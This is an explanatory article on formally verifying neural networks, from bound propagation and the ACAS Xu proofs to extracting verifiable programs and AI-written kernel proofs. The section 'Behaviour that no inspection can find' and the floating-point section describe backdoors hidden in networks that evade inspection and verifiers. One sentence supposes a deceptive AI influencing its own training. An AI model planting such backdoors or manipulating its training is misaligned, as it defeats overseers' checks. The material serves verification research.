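Clipping a network's output to a range guarantees that the output stays in that range, without any proof about the network itself. Few useful properties are that easy to enforce from outside the network. For example, guaranteeing that a network gives a photograph the same label when its pixels change slightly requires reasoning about the network's learned parameters.

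Verification tools usually represent the assumption as a region X of inputs and the specification as a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the photograph, X contains every image that differs from the original by at most a small amount at each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the original label.

### Bounds and cases

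A network with two units is enough to show how the proofs work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z). Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y is at most 1. It is true because y is the absolute value of x.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which no single x can cause.

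Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Splitting always works in principle for networks made of ReLUs, because fixing the sign of every unit's input turns the network into a linear function, whose maximum is easy to find. But if n units could have inputs of either sign, there may be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 such units.

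Better bounds reduce the number of cases. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel, so the proof needs no cases. This method is called linear bound propagation.

Lines can also be too loose. The two-unit clamp max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never outputs more than 1, but if x lies between −1 and 2, intervals give an upper bound of only 2, and the best lines give 4/3. A single split on the sign of x finishes the proof. If x is negative, both units output 0. Otherwise the first unit outputs exactly x, and the second outputs at least x − 1 whatever the sign of its input, so the clamp's output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

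The strongest tools automate this combination, known as branch and bound. A tool first computes bounds for the whole region. If the bounds don't settle the claim, it splits on one unit, or cuts the input region in two, and computes new bounds for each half. It drops the halves that the bounds settle and keeps splitting the others. It also runs the network on promising inputs to look for counterexamples. The worst case is still 2ⁿ, but one split often settles many other units.

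### The aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times larger than any verified before. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The original ACAS Xu design looked up each manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions.

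Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows a ReLU to have an output that doesn't match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits into cases only if repeated repairs fail. It often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One was that a particular network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof took more than five hours and 58,914 splits. Six others held, although for one the tool ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. Another failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. One was too hard to settle. The last failed because a network disagreed with the original table, a fault that simulations had already suggested.

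The team also proved that small changes to particular inputs would not change the advice. Proving this for all inputs at once was harder, because the tool had to compare two copies of the network over the whole input space. The proof for all inputs worked only for small networks.

*Reluplex* also contains a proof that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

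1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One unit can therefore check a condition such as "a or b or c". A network that adds up n such conditions can output n only if some input satisfies them all. Proving that the output always stays below n means proving that the puzzle has no solution, which makes the verification problem coNP-complete. Like Yao's hardness result, this concerns the worst case and not any particular network.

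### What the tools can do now

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. They are part of an annual competition that has compared verification tools since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, first of seven tools. The same tool beat twelve others in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Three tools, including the winner, settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

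In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no incorrect answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the winner, on selected tasks.

| Task | Learned numbers in each network | Proved | Refuted | Total problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
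| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Image classification (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

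The overall rate falls to 91% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the problems. The table also shows that how many learned numbers a network has is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but only about 60% of the properties of transformers almost 2,000 times smaller.

How much a proof guarantees depends heavily on the size of the input region. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. In another task, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems about whether a robot's vision network still recognises an object after the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A proof about such a movement is valid but covers very little of what a robot will see.

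Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classifies 84% of the test images correctly, and a tool can prove that 66% would still be classified correctly if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For another network, with changes of up to 8/255, the figures are only 57% and 35%. Even with these specially trained networks, about 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

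Verification is also useful when it disproves a property. The sentence classifiers are meant to recognise sentences such as those asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers rephrased each sentence, drew a box around the resulting lists, and checked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. They found counterexamples in 61% of cases. Some of these may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs in the other cases don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

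The verifiers also make mistakes. Organisers marked at least one answer from eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from a single unfinished tool with a known bug. More fundamentally, when a tool claims that a property holds, the competition does not yet require it to supply a proof that another program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs. Without such a proof, anyone who relies on the claim has to trust the whole verifier. The organisers want to require these proofs eventually.

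### Transformers and language models

The transformers in the competition are much simpler than those in practical use. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. They reach only about 60% accuracy on a ten-category image task.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a breakthrough, but the designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so a tool that approved everything could get a perfect score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks and settled far fewer of the CIFAR-100 problems than the winner.

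Useful regions of text are hard to describe, a problem that verifiers of language models face but verifiers of image models don't. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model would have to try them all in the worst case. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

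An alternative is to limit how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input, which would make many proofs easier. But the same paper argues that this would stop the model from focusing its attention sharply on particular tokens, which it needs to do to carry out algorithms.

Researchers have proved narrower facts about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds on attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The bounds hold for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. They show that an observation about what the model attends to also holds for nearby inputs, but they are far from a guarantee about what the model will write.

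Verifiers also have to compromise on completeness for larger networks. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers usually remain sound at scale by sometimes leaving a claim undecided.

### Real numbers and real computers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, the simplification that Hatfield-Dodds objected to. Computers round, so the result can depend on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, but 1 in the 64-bit format.

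Rounding can make a verifier's calculations wrong. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and so could not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this was a practical weakness by developing an efficient way to find inputs for which a verifier's claims about a trained network were false.

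A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool with this option, which is slower and doesn't run on GPUs. It also solves only part of the problem, because the proof is still about a network that computes with real numbers.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that calculates a sum whose result depends on the number format or the order of the additions. The unit uses this result to detect a particular kind of computer or software and switch on a hidden behaviour. The network was right 98% of the time with the behaviour off and 0.1% of the time with it on.

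One of these networks stopped showing its hidden behaviour when the same software on the same GPU processed ten images at a time instead of one. The team tested eight verifiers, and each missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. Several had correctly bounded the real-number network, but that is a different mathematical object from the network that runs.

An ordinary network has no such unit, and rounding usually changes its outputs only slightly, but even a slight change can matter when a proof leaves little margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs existing verifiers produce. To settle borderline cases, the competition's organisers check counterexamples on one fixed version of the software and don't penalise a tool if its counterexample misses by 0.0001 or less.

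The most direct remedy is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes efforts to do this by writing the network as C code and applying software verification tools. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the network's exact number format, rounding rules and order of operations. But GPUs are fast partly because they do many additions in parallel, in an order that may vary from run to run. A verifier could instead allow for the largest error that any order can cause, though this would loosen the bounds. Fixing the order seems quite feasible for a small aircraft controller on a dedicated chip, but it would be much harder for a large language model spread across many GPUs.

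### Proofs from understanding a network

The methods so far treat a network as a long series of arithmetic operations. A person who understood how the network worked might find a much shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's learned numbers carry out.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small transformers, with a single attention-only layer, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 90% of lists".

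The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the list. There are almost 17 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and about 280 trillion lists of eight.

An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If attention focuses on the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output, the proof doesn't have to check every list. It can show that attention always favors larger numbers over smaller ones by a large enough margin, and then bound the effect of everything else. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance.

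A proof that ignores more detail about a network is shorter, but it has to allow for the worst case in whatever it ignores, so it guarantees a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network better improves this trade-off between the proof's length and the tightness of its bound on accuracy. They could also use the tightness of the bound to grade an explanation of how the network works, since a wrong explanation tends to give a looser bound.

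The main obstacle was what the team called "compounding structureless errors". A trained network never follows a neat algorithm exactly. Its weights also contain many small deviations with no apparent pattern. A short proof can't treat each one separately, so it has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction at once, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. These worst-case allowances grow from one part of the network to the next. The team also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about how the network copies the chosen number to its output.

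Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For the group they studied most closely, their proofs took about a third as long to run as checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress on a different kind of network, but a language model would need a far larger saving than threefold.

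### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, tries to avoid such errors by studying heuristic arguments instead of proofs. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them.

Suppose a network's output contains 10,000 errors of 0.01 each, and any of them could be positive or negative. A proof based only on these facts has to allow for a total error of 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total will typically be around 1. A heuristic argument would use the smaller figure as its estimate, which would have to change if someone found that half the errors always have the same sign.

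This makes heuristic arguments unsound in the sense that matters for formal verification. A new observation can overturn a heuristic estimate, but not a valid proof. In return, the center hopes to estimate things that neither proofs nor tests can, such as the probability of a catastrophic action that a model takes only once in a billion uses.

Early results were mixed. In 2024, researchers at the center tried to estimate how often small language models would produce certain very rare tokens. One method, closer in spirit to a heuristic argument, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated. Another searched for inputs that made the rare token more likely, then corrected the estimate for favoring those inputs. Both methods beat ordinary random sampling, but the search method did better.

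The approach also needs some reason to think that good explanations exist. In 2025 the center conjectured that if a circuit has a certain property that would be astronomically unlikely in a random circuit, some short piece of evidence distinguishes that circuit from nearly all random ones. The evidence need not prove that the circuit has the property. The hope behind the conjecture is that networks don't behave in remarkable ways by coincidence.

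The independence assumption is most worrying when somebody has an incentive to break it. An attacker who designs a network, or a deceptive AI system that influences its own training, could create a connection that nobody has noticed.

### Behaviour that no inspection can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved that someone who trains a network can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient inspection will find. Unlike the backdoors Szász and colleagues built, this kind is triggered by the input rather than by the computer running the network. Whoever holds a secret key can slightly change any input to get the output they want.

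One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, cryptographic codes that prove who wrote a message. The network checks whether faint details of the input contain a valid signature, and if they do, it produces the output the attacker chose. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so ordinary testing would practically never trigger the backdoor. An inspector who could read the network's weights might still notice the signature check.

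Another version withstands even that inspection, though the proof covers only certain simple networks and training methods. These methods start with some of the network's weights chosen at random. The attacker instead chooses these weights in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. Telling a backdoored network from a clean one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

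If the cryptographic assumption holds, a fast, sound verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks as robust (meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer). A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored networks, because they aren't robust. If it could quickly certify more than a tiny fraction of the honest ones, it would be a fast way to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out.

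The result therefore rules out a general procedure that quickly certifies any finished network from an untrusted source as free of backdoors. It doesn't rule out proofs about networks that developers design to be verifiable, such as the small ones for aircraft, or evidence from the developer that an inspector couldn't find alone. For example, a developer could generate the starting weights from a public source of randomness and prove that the training program used them. This would prevent a backdoor from being hidden in the choice of starting weights, but it would require access to the training process, which someone who only downloads the finished network doesn't have.

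## Whether what a network has learned can be moved into a checkable program

Developers who can't verify a network may still be able to derive a program from it that they can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro summarize this part of their plan as "The black box helps for learning, not for execution."

Developers can get from a network to ordinary code in two ways. They can translate the network, either by copying its behaviour or by working out which algorithm its weights carry out. They can also have a capable model write the program directly.

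In both cases, developers only need to prove that the program meets its specification, not that it behaves exactly like the network. Proving exact equivalence would be as hard as verifying the network directly, and an equivalent program would have all of the network's mistakes.

### Copying behaviour into a decision tree

A decision tree is a program that chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as "is the ball more than 3 units to the left?" *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, a method for turning a network that plays a game or controls a machine into a decision tree.

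VIPER first records what the network does in many situations and fits a tree to the records. The tree then acts in the network's place. Its mistakes lead to situations the network never reached, so VIPER adds the network's choices there to the records and fits a new tree. After repeating this many times, it keeps the best tree. VIPER also gives greater weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm, which keeps the trees small. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

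Bastani and colleagues proved the most about a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree for this game had only 31 nodes. To prove that the tree never loses, they showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length.

The first attempt at the proof failed because the solver Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding one test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 completed the proof in under five seconds. The original network didn't make this mistake, but they couldn't tell whether it made others.

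Their other results were more limited. For a cart balancing a pole, they used simplified physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. They couldn't prove that the tree for the real Atari game never loses, because they had no mathematical model of the game. They could only calculate how much the inputs could change before the tree would choose a different move, which took under three seconds for each of five game states. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

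The Atari tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so other software had to extract them from the screen. For a simulated running robot, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and scored 4% lower than the network. A solver may be able to check a tree of that size, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the decisions of very deep trees.

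### Reading an algorithm from the weights

VIPER uses only a network's choices. MIPS, a method presented in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), examines the network's internal workings. It works on small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and update a few internal numbers at each step.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect accuracy on test data. It then simplifies the weights in ways that preserve the network's behaviour, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers. Next, it records the internal numbers and looks for clusters. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into just four clusters, which is what two bits can represent. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. Finally, MIPS lists how the bits change at each step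 and searches for the shortest formulas that produce those changes. With clearer names, the resulting program is:

```
carry = 0
for s, t in zip(first, second):   # lowest digits first
    output.append(s ^ t ^ carry)
    carry = s + t + carry > 1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. At every step, s + t + carry equals the output digit plus twice the new carry. Each column is therefore correct, and so is the whole sum, for numbers of any length, if there is room for the last carry. Michaud and colleagues wrote a proof by hand in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

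MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks that a network had mastered. It could extract addition in base 2 but not in base 3. Some extractions failed because noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table of changes, so no simple formula fitted the table. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities, which don't form clusters.

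Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) have since extended this work to transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Weights to Code*, they designed a transformer that is easy to translate into a program. Each of its attention heads learns to copy a single value from one position, and each of its small arithmetic units takes only two inputs. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks and closely matched five others that involve continuous quantities, such as a swinging spring that gradually slows down. However, the program for motion in a magnetic field was right only 2% of the time. The program for binary addition got 99% of its outputs right, but the remaining errors rule out a proof that it adds correctly.

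In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated ordinary transformers with up to four layers into RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. They proved that an exact translation always exists if one component of the network behaves linearly, but it can be very long. The translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text had 16,201,616 lines. After they removed everything that made little difference to the output, three lines remained, which count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

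Translating a network into ordinary code, with a line for every multiplication, doesn't make it easier to verify. The benefit comes from finding a much simpler program that still does the job. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as a success if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs, so somebody would still have to prove that the short program is correct.

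### Having a model write the program

Language models can now write programs that compete with trained networks, without anyone examining the weights. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write Python programs to play 16 one-player text games. The model revised each program about 89 times on average, using feedback from the game. The programs scored 0.870 on average, compared with 0.673 for Gemini 2.5 Flash playing directly and 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 beat the programs on five games, lost on three and tied on eight.

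Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of tasks in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated environments and had it write programs to act in them. In 15 of 16 tasks where the model could test its programs, the programs beat networks trained by a standard trial-and-error method. The programs won at least 99% of battles on three of four maps in the strategy game StarCraft, using readable rules such as retreating when an enemy comes within 2.8 units.

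On other tasks, the model had to work from recorded data without testing its programs. The table compares its average scores with those of the best of six methods that train networks on such data.

| Task | Program | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 177 | 62 |
| Walking a simulated robot through a maze | 72 | 63 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90 | 54 |
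| Following instructions in a grid world (% success) | 99 | 65 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 60 | 81 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17 | 35 |

The programs had an advantage in this comparison, because the model could read how each environment worked, while the networks had to learn it from data. Even so, the programs did worse at movement and manipulation, which need precise continuous control. Some of the programs also resembled learned models more than ordinary code. In one running task, the model fitted a statistical formula to 10,000 recorded steps, and such a formula may be no easier to reason about than a small network.

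Zhang and colleagues didn't prove anything about the programs. But the source code that guides a model's actions could also let a verifier determine what each action will do, so these simulated environments would be a good place to attempt proofs. Industry has similar opportunities where engineers already have a reliable simulator. For example, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used language models to write readable controllers for rolling hot steel. Choosing from a small set of controllers for each job worked better than using the single best one for every job, though a proof would then have to cover the choice as well.

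The deployed program can even be a network, if it is small enough. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Gross had language models write the weights of small networks. A tool called Storm then examined every situation each network could reach and calculated the probability that the network met a formal requirement. In all 18 runs on three small environments, the network achieved the best possible probability. A separate test with a fuel-reserve requirement showed that imitating optimal actions more closely doesn't necessarily make a network safer. One model edited its network to raise its agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the edit broke the safety requirement, and the model needed Storm's feedback to repair it.

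### Tegmark's conjecture

This approach is limited by how much of a powerful network's knowledge can be converted into code. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can convert a larger share of what they know. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he said that "cats can't code" but that he expects systems close to superintelligence to be very good at analysing and exporting their own knowledge.

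Models have clearly become better at writing programs. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo failed more than half of Michaud and colleagues' simple list tasks, and less than three years later GPT-6 Astra could write programs that win StarCraft battles. But the conjecture is about the share of a model's knowledge that it can write as code. If a new model knows four times as much as an older one but can write only twice as much as code, that share has halved. The recent programs also relied heavily on game feedback and source code, so they don't show how much the models could have written from their own knowledge.

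Huang and colleagues' results provide some indirect support for the conjecture. They trained networks on short texts and tested them on texts up to three times as long. Extraction succeeded for 17 of the 22 tasks where networks still worked on the longer texts, and for none of the six where they didn't. A network that has learned a general rule seems easier to translate than one that relies on many special cases. If more intelligent networks rely more on general rules, the conjecture becomes more plausible. However, the networks were tiny and each had only one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They expect to find simple programs only for particular tasks within the model.

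Another reason for doubt is that people can't write down how they recognise a cat. Some knowledge may consist of so many small details that no short program can capture it, however intelligent the person or model that has it. A direct test would compare how well successive models do a broad set of tasks with how well the programs they write do them. Lou and colleagues' games are a small test of this kind, and the programs did better than the model that wrote them. But the test left out nine games that involve free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to work out who is lying.

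### Perception, language and judgement

The main objection to extraction is that ordinary code won't match networks at the tasks people most want them for. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance once a good algorithm is known. That expectation is reasonable for adding numbers or steering through a maze, but nobody knows a compact algorithm for understanding a photograph or a conversation.

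The successful programs mostly avoid this problem. VIPER's tree received the ball's position as a number. The grid world's instructions come from a small artificial subset of English. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code that sets where a humanoid robot should stand and reach, but a separate low-level policy controls its movements. This evidence supports replacing networks where the inputs are already clear and the rules are known, but it is of little use for judging other cases.

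Web caching is a task where a program could plausibly replace a network. A cache stores copies of popular pages, and when it is full it must choose which to delete. A network could learn to predict which pages people will request again. But in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had language models write deletion rules as code, and these rules beat established ones on standard records of web traffic. Engineers could prove that such a cache never exceeds its storage limit, always finds something to delete when it needs space, and returns each page exactly as it was stored. They couldn't prove that it will keep the right pages, since that depends on future requests, but a wrong guess only makes a page load more slowly.

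Suppose a clinic uses a language model to pick out patients' messages that need a doctor's attention the same day. Nobody has a full specification of an urgent message or a compact program that recognises one. Engineers could still prove that the surrounding software never loses a message and that every message containing the words "chest pain" goes to a doctor. If the model can only add messages to the urgent list, this guarantee holds whatever mistakes it makes. But the clinic uses the model to catch urgent messages without those words, such as one saying that an arm has felt heavy since breakfast, and no proof covers whether the model will catch them.

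Extraction also does not make the original network safe while developers train and study it. The blog Bayesian Investor points out a conflict with Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that powerful hardware should run only proven programs, because training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. The blog suggests that developers may have to prove that no information can leave the training run except through the process that checks for safety. That proof would cover the software around the network, and developers would need it before extracting anything.

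## What AI systems have proved about real software

Engineers have long been able to prove, for example, that a program never loses a message, but few organisations could afford to. The usual benchmark is the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C. By Kleppmann's figures, verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. That is about half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of C, even though the team had designed the kernel with the proof in mind.

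seL4 was an expensive case. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, puts the usual ratio at three to ten lines of proof per line of code. But large projects still often take experts years, so formal verification has mostly protected a few critical components such as kernels, compilers and cryptography.

### From short functions to whole projects

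In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark for vericoding, the task of writing a program together with its proof. Off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies programs in the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because Dafny's solver automates most of the reasoning, while a model working in Lean has to write much more of the proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the three figures aren't directly comparable.

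Models at this stage needed close supervision on longer tasks. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert was surprised by how many complex proof steps Claude Code could complete alone, but still had to act as its "project manager".

Tan's thesis, which Tegmark supervised, tried two ways to improve on this. The first trained open models in Dafny, using the verifier's result as the reward. This raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, after Tan removed tasks whose specifications were so weak that the models could satisfy them without solving the problem. The second left the model unchanged and used software to split each Lean proof into smaller goals. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, this succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when the model simply repaired its failed attempts.

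The strongest models have nearly solved some benchmarks of short functions. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, Claude Code proved programs correct against sound reference specifications for 87.5% of problems. A later version of the paper, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), focuses on the benchmark instead, because 80 of the 161 reference specifications turned out to be arguably wrong.

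A model that scores well on short functions may not be able to verify a large project, where thousands of functions depend on one another. In May 2026, Tan tried the same approach on tasks from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal, and got weak preliminary results.

But people on some projects were already reporting large time savings. Category Labs, a blockchain company, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that every transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. It now expects AI to do more than 95% of such a proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a 39,000-line project on the Move programming language's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that rejects unsafe uses of memory. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though it still needed human insight in places.

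### The xv6 kernel

The most detailed evidence comes from xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the whole kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code agents to write the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including building the logical framework from scratch.

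xv6 is slightly smaller than seL4 but difficult to verify in other ways. Its authors didn't write it with a proof in mind. It runs on several processor cores at once, and an interrupt can arrive while the kernel itself is running. It also includes a file system, which has to stay consistent if the power fails halfway through a write.

When several cores share memory, their steps can run in a huge number of different orders, and the order can change the result. Suppose a shared counter holds 5 and two cores each add one to it by loading the value, adding one and storing the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one addition is lost. Two cores that take three steps each can interleave them in 20 ways. With 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion ways, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model has eight cores rather than two.

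Programmers prevent lost additions with a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof handles locks with concurrent separation logic, which treats permission to use a piece of memory as something that only one party can own at a time. For the counter, the proof maintains this invariant:

**Either the lock is 0 and the lock owns the counter, or the lock is 1 and the core that took it owns the counter.**

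To take the lock, a core uses an instruction that writes 1 and reads the old value in a single step. If the old value was 0, the core owns the counter. If it was 1, another core has the lock, so this core tries again. While a core owns the counter, the proof can treat it as the only core in the machine, because no other core has permission to touch that memory. A general theorem shows that proofs in this style hold for every possible interleaving, so the kernel proof doesn't have to go through the 138 billion cases.

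The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel rather than its C code. Any compiler mistake would appear in those bytes, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The proof also covers the start-up code and the hand-written assembly, which are both on seL4's list of assumptions.

A drawback of working at this level is that a small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs about functions that nobody edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that repairing these proofs by hand after each compilation would be impractical, but that the agents can do it with little help.

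The theorem about the kernel has four main consequences:

- The kernel never fails one of its own assertions, frees the same memory twice or jumps to an arbitrary address.
- A program running on the kernel can't corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever code the program contains.
- The files on disk stay consistent through any combination of simultaneous requests and power failures.
- The kernel never uses the hardware in a way that leaves its behaviour undefined.

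### "echo hello world"

These properties are technical, and a mistake in stating them could be hard to notice. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore also proved a theorem about what a person sees at the console. In its simplest case, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, such as `exec echo failed`.

The result is less trivial than it sounds. Before those words appear, the kernel has to start the processor cores, set up memory, find the `echo` program on the disk, load it, run it and pass its output to the console. A bug in any of these steps could change the output. The theorem rules this out for every interleaving of the cores and for a power failure at any moment.

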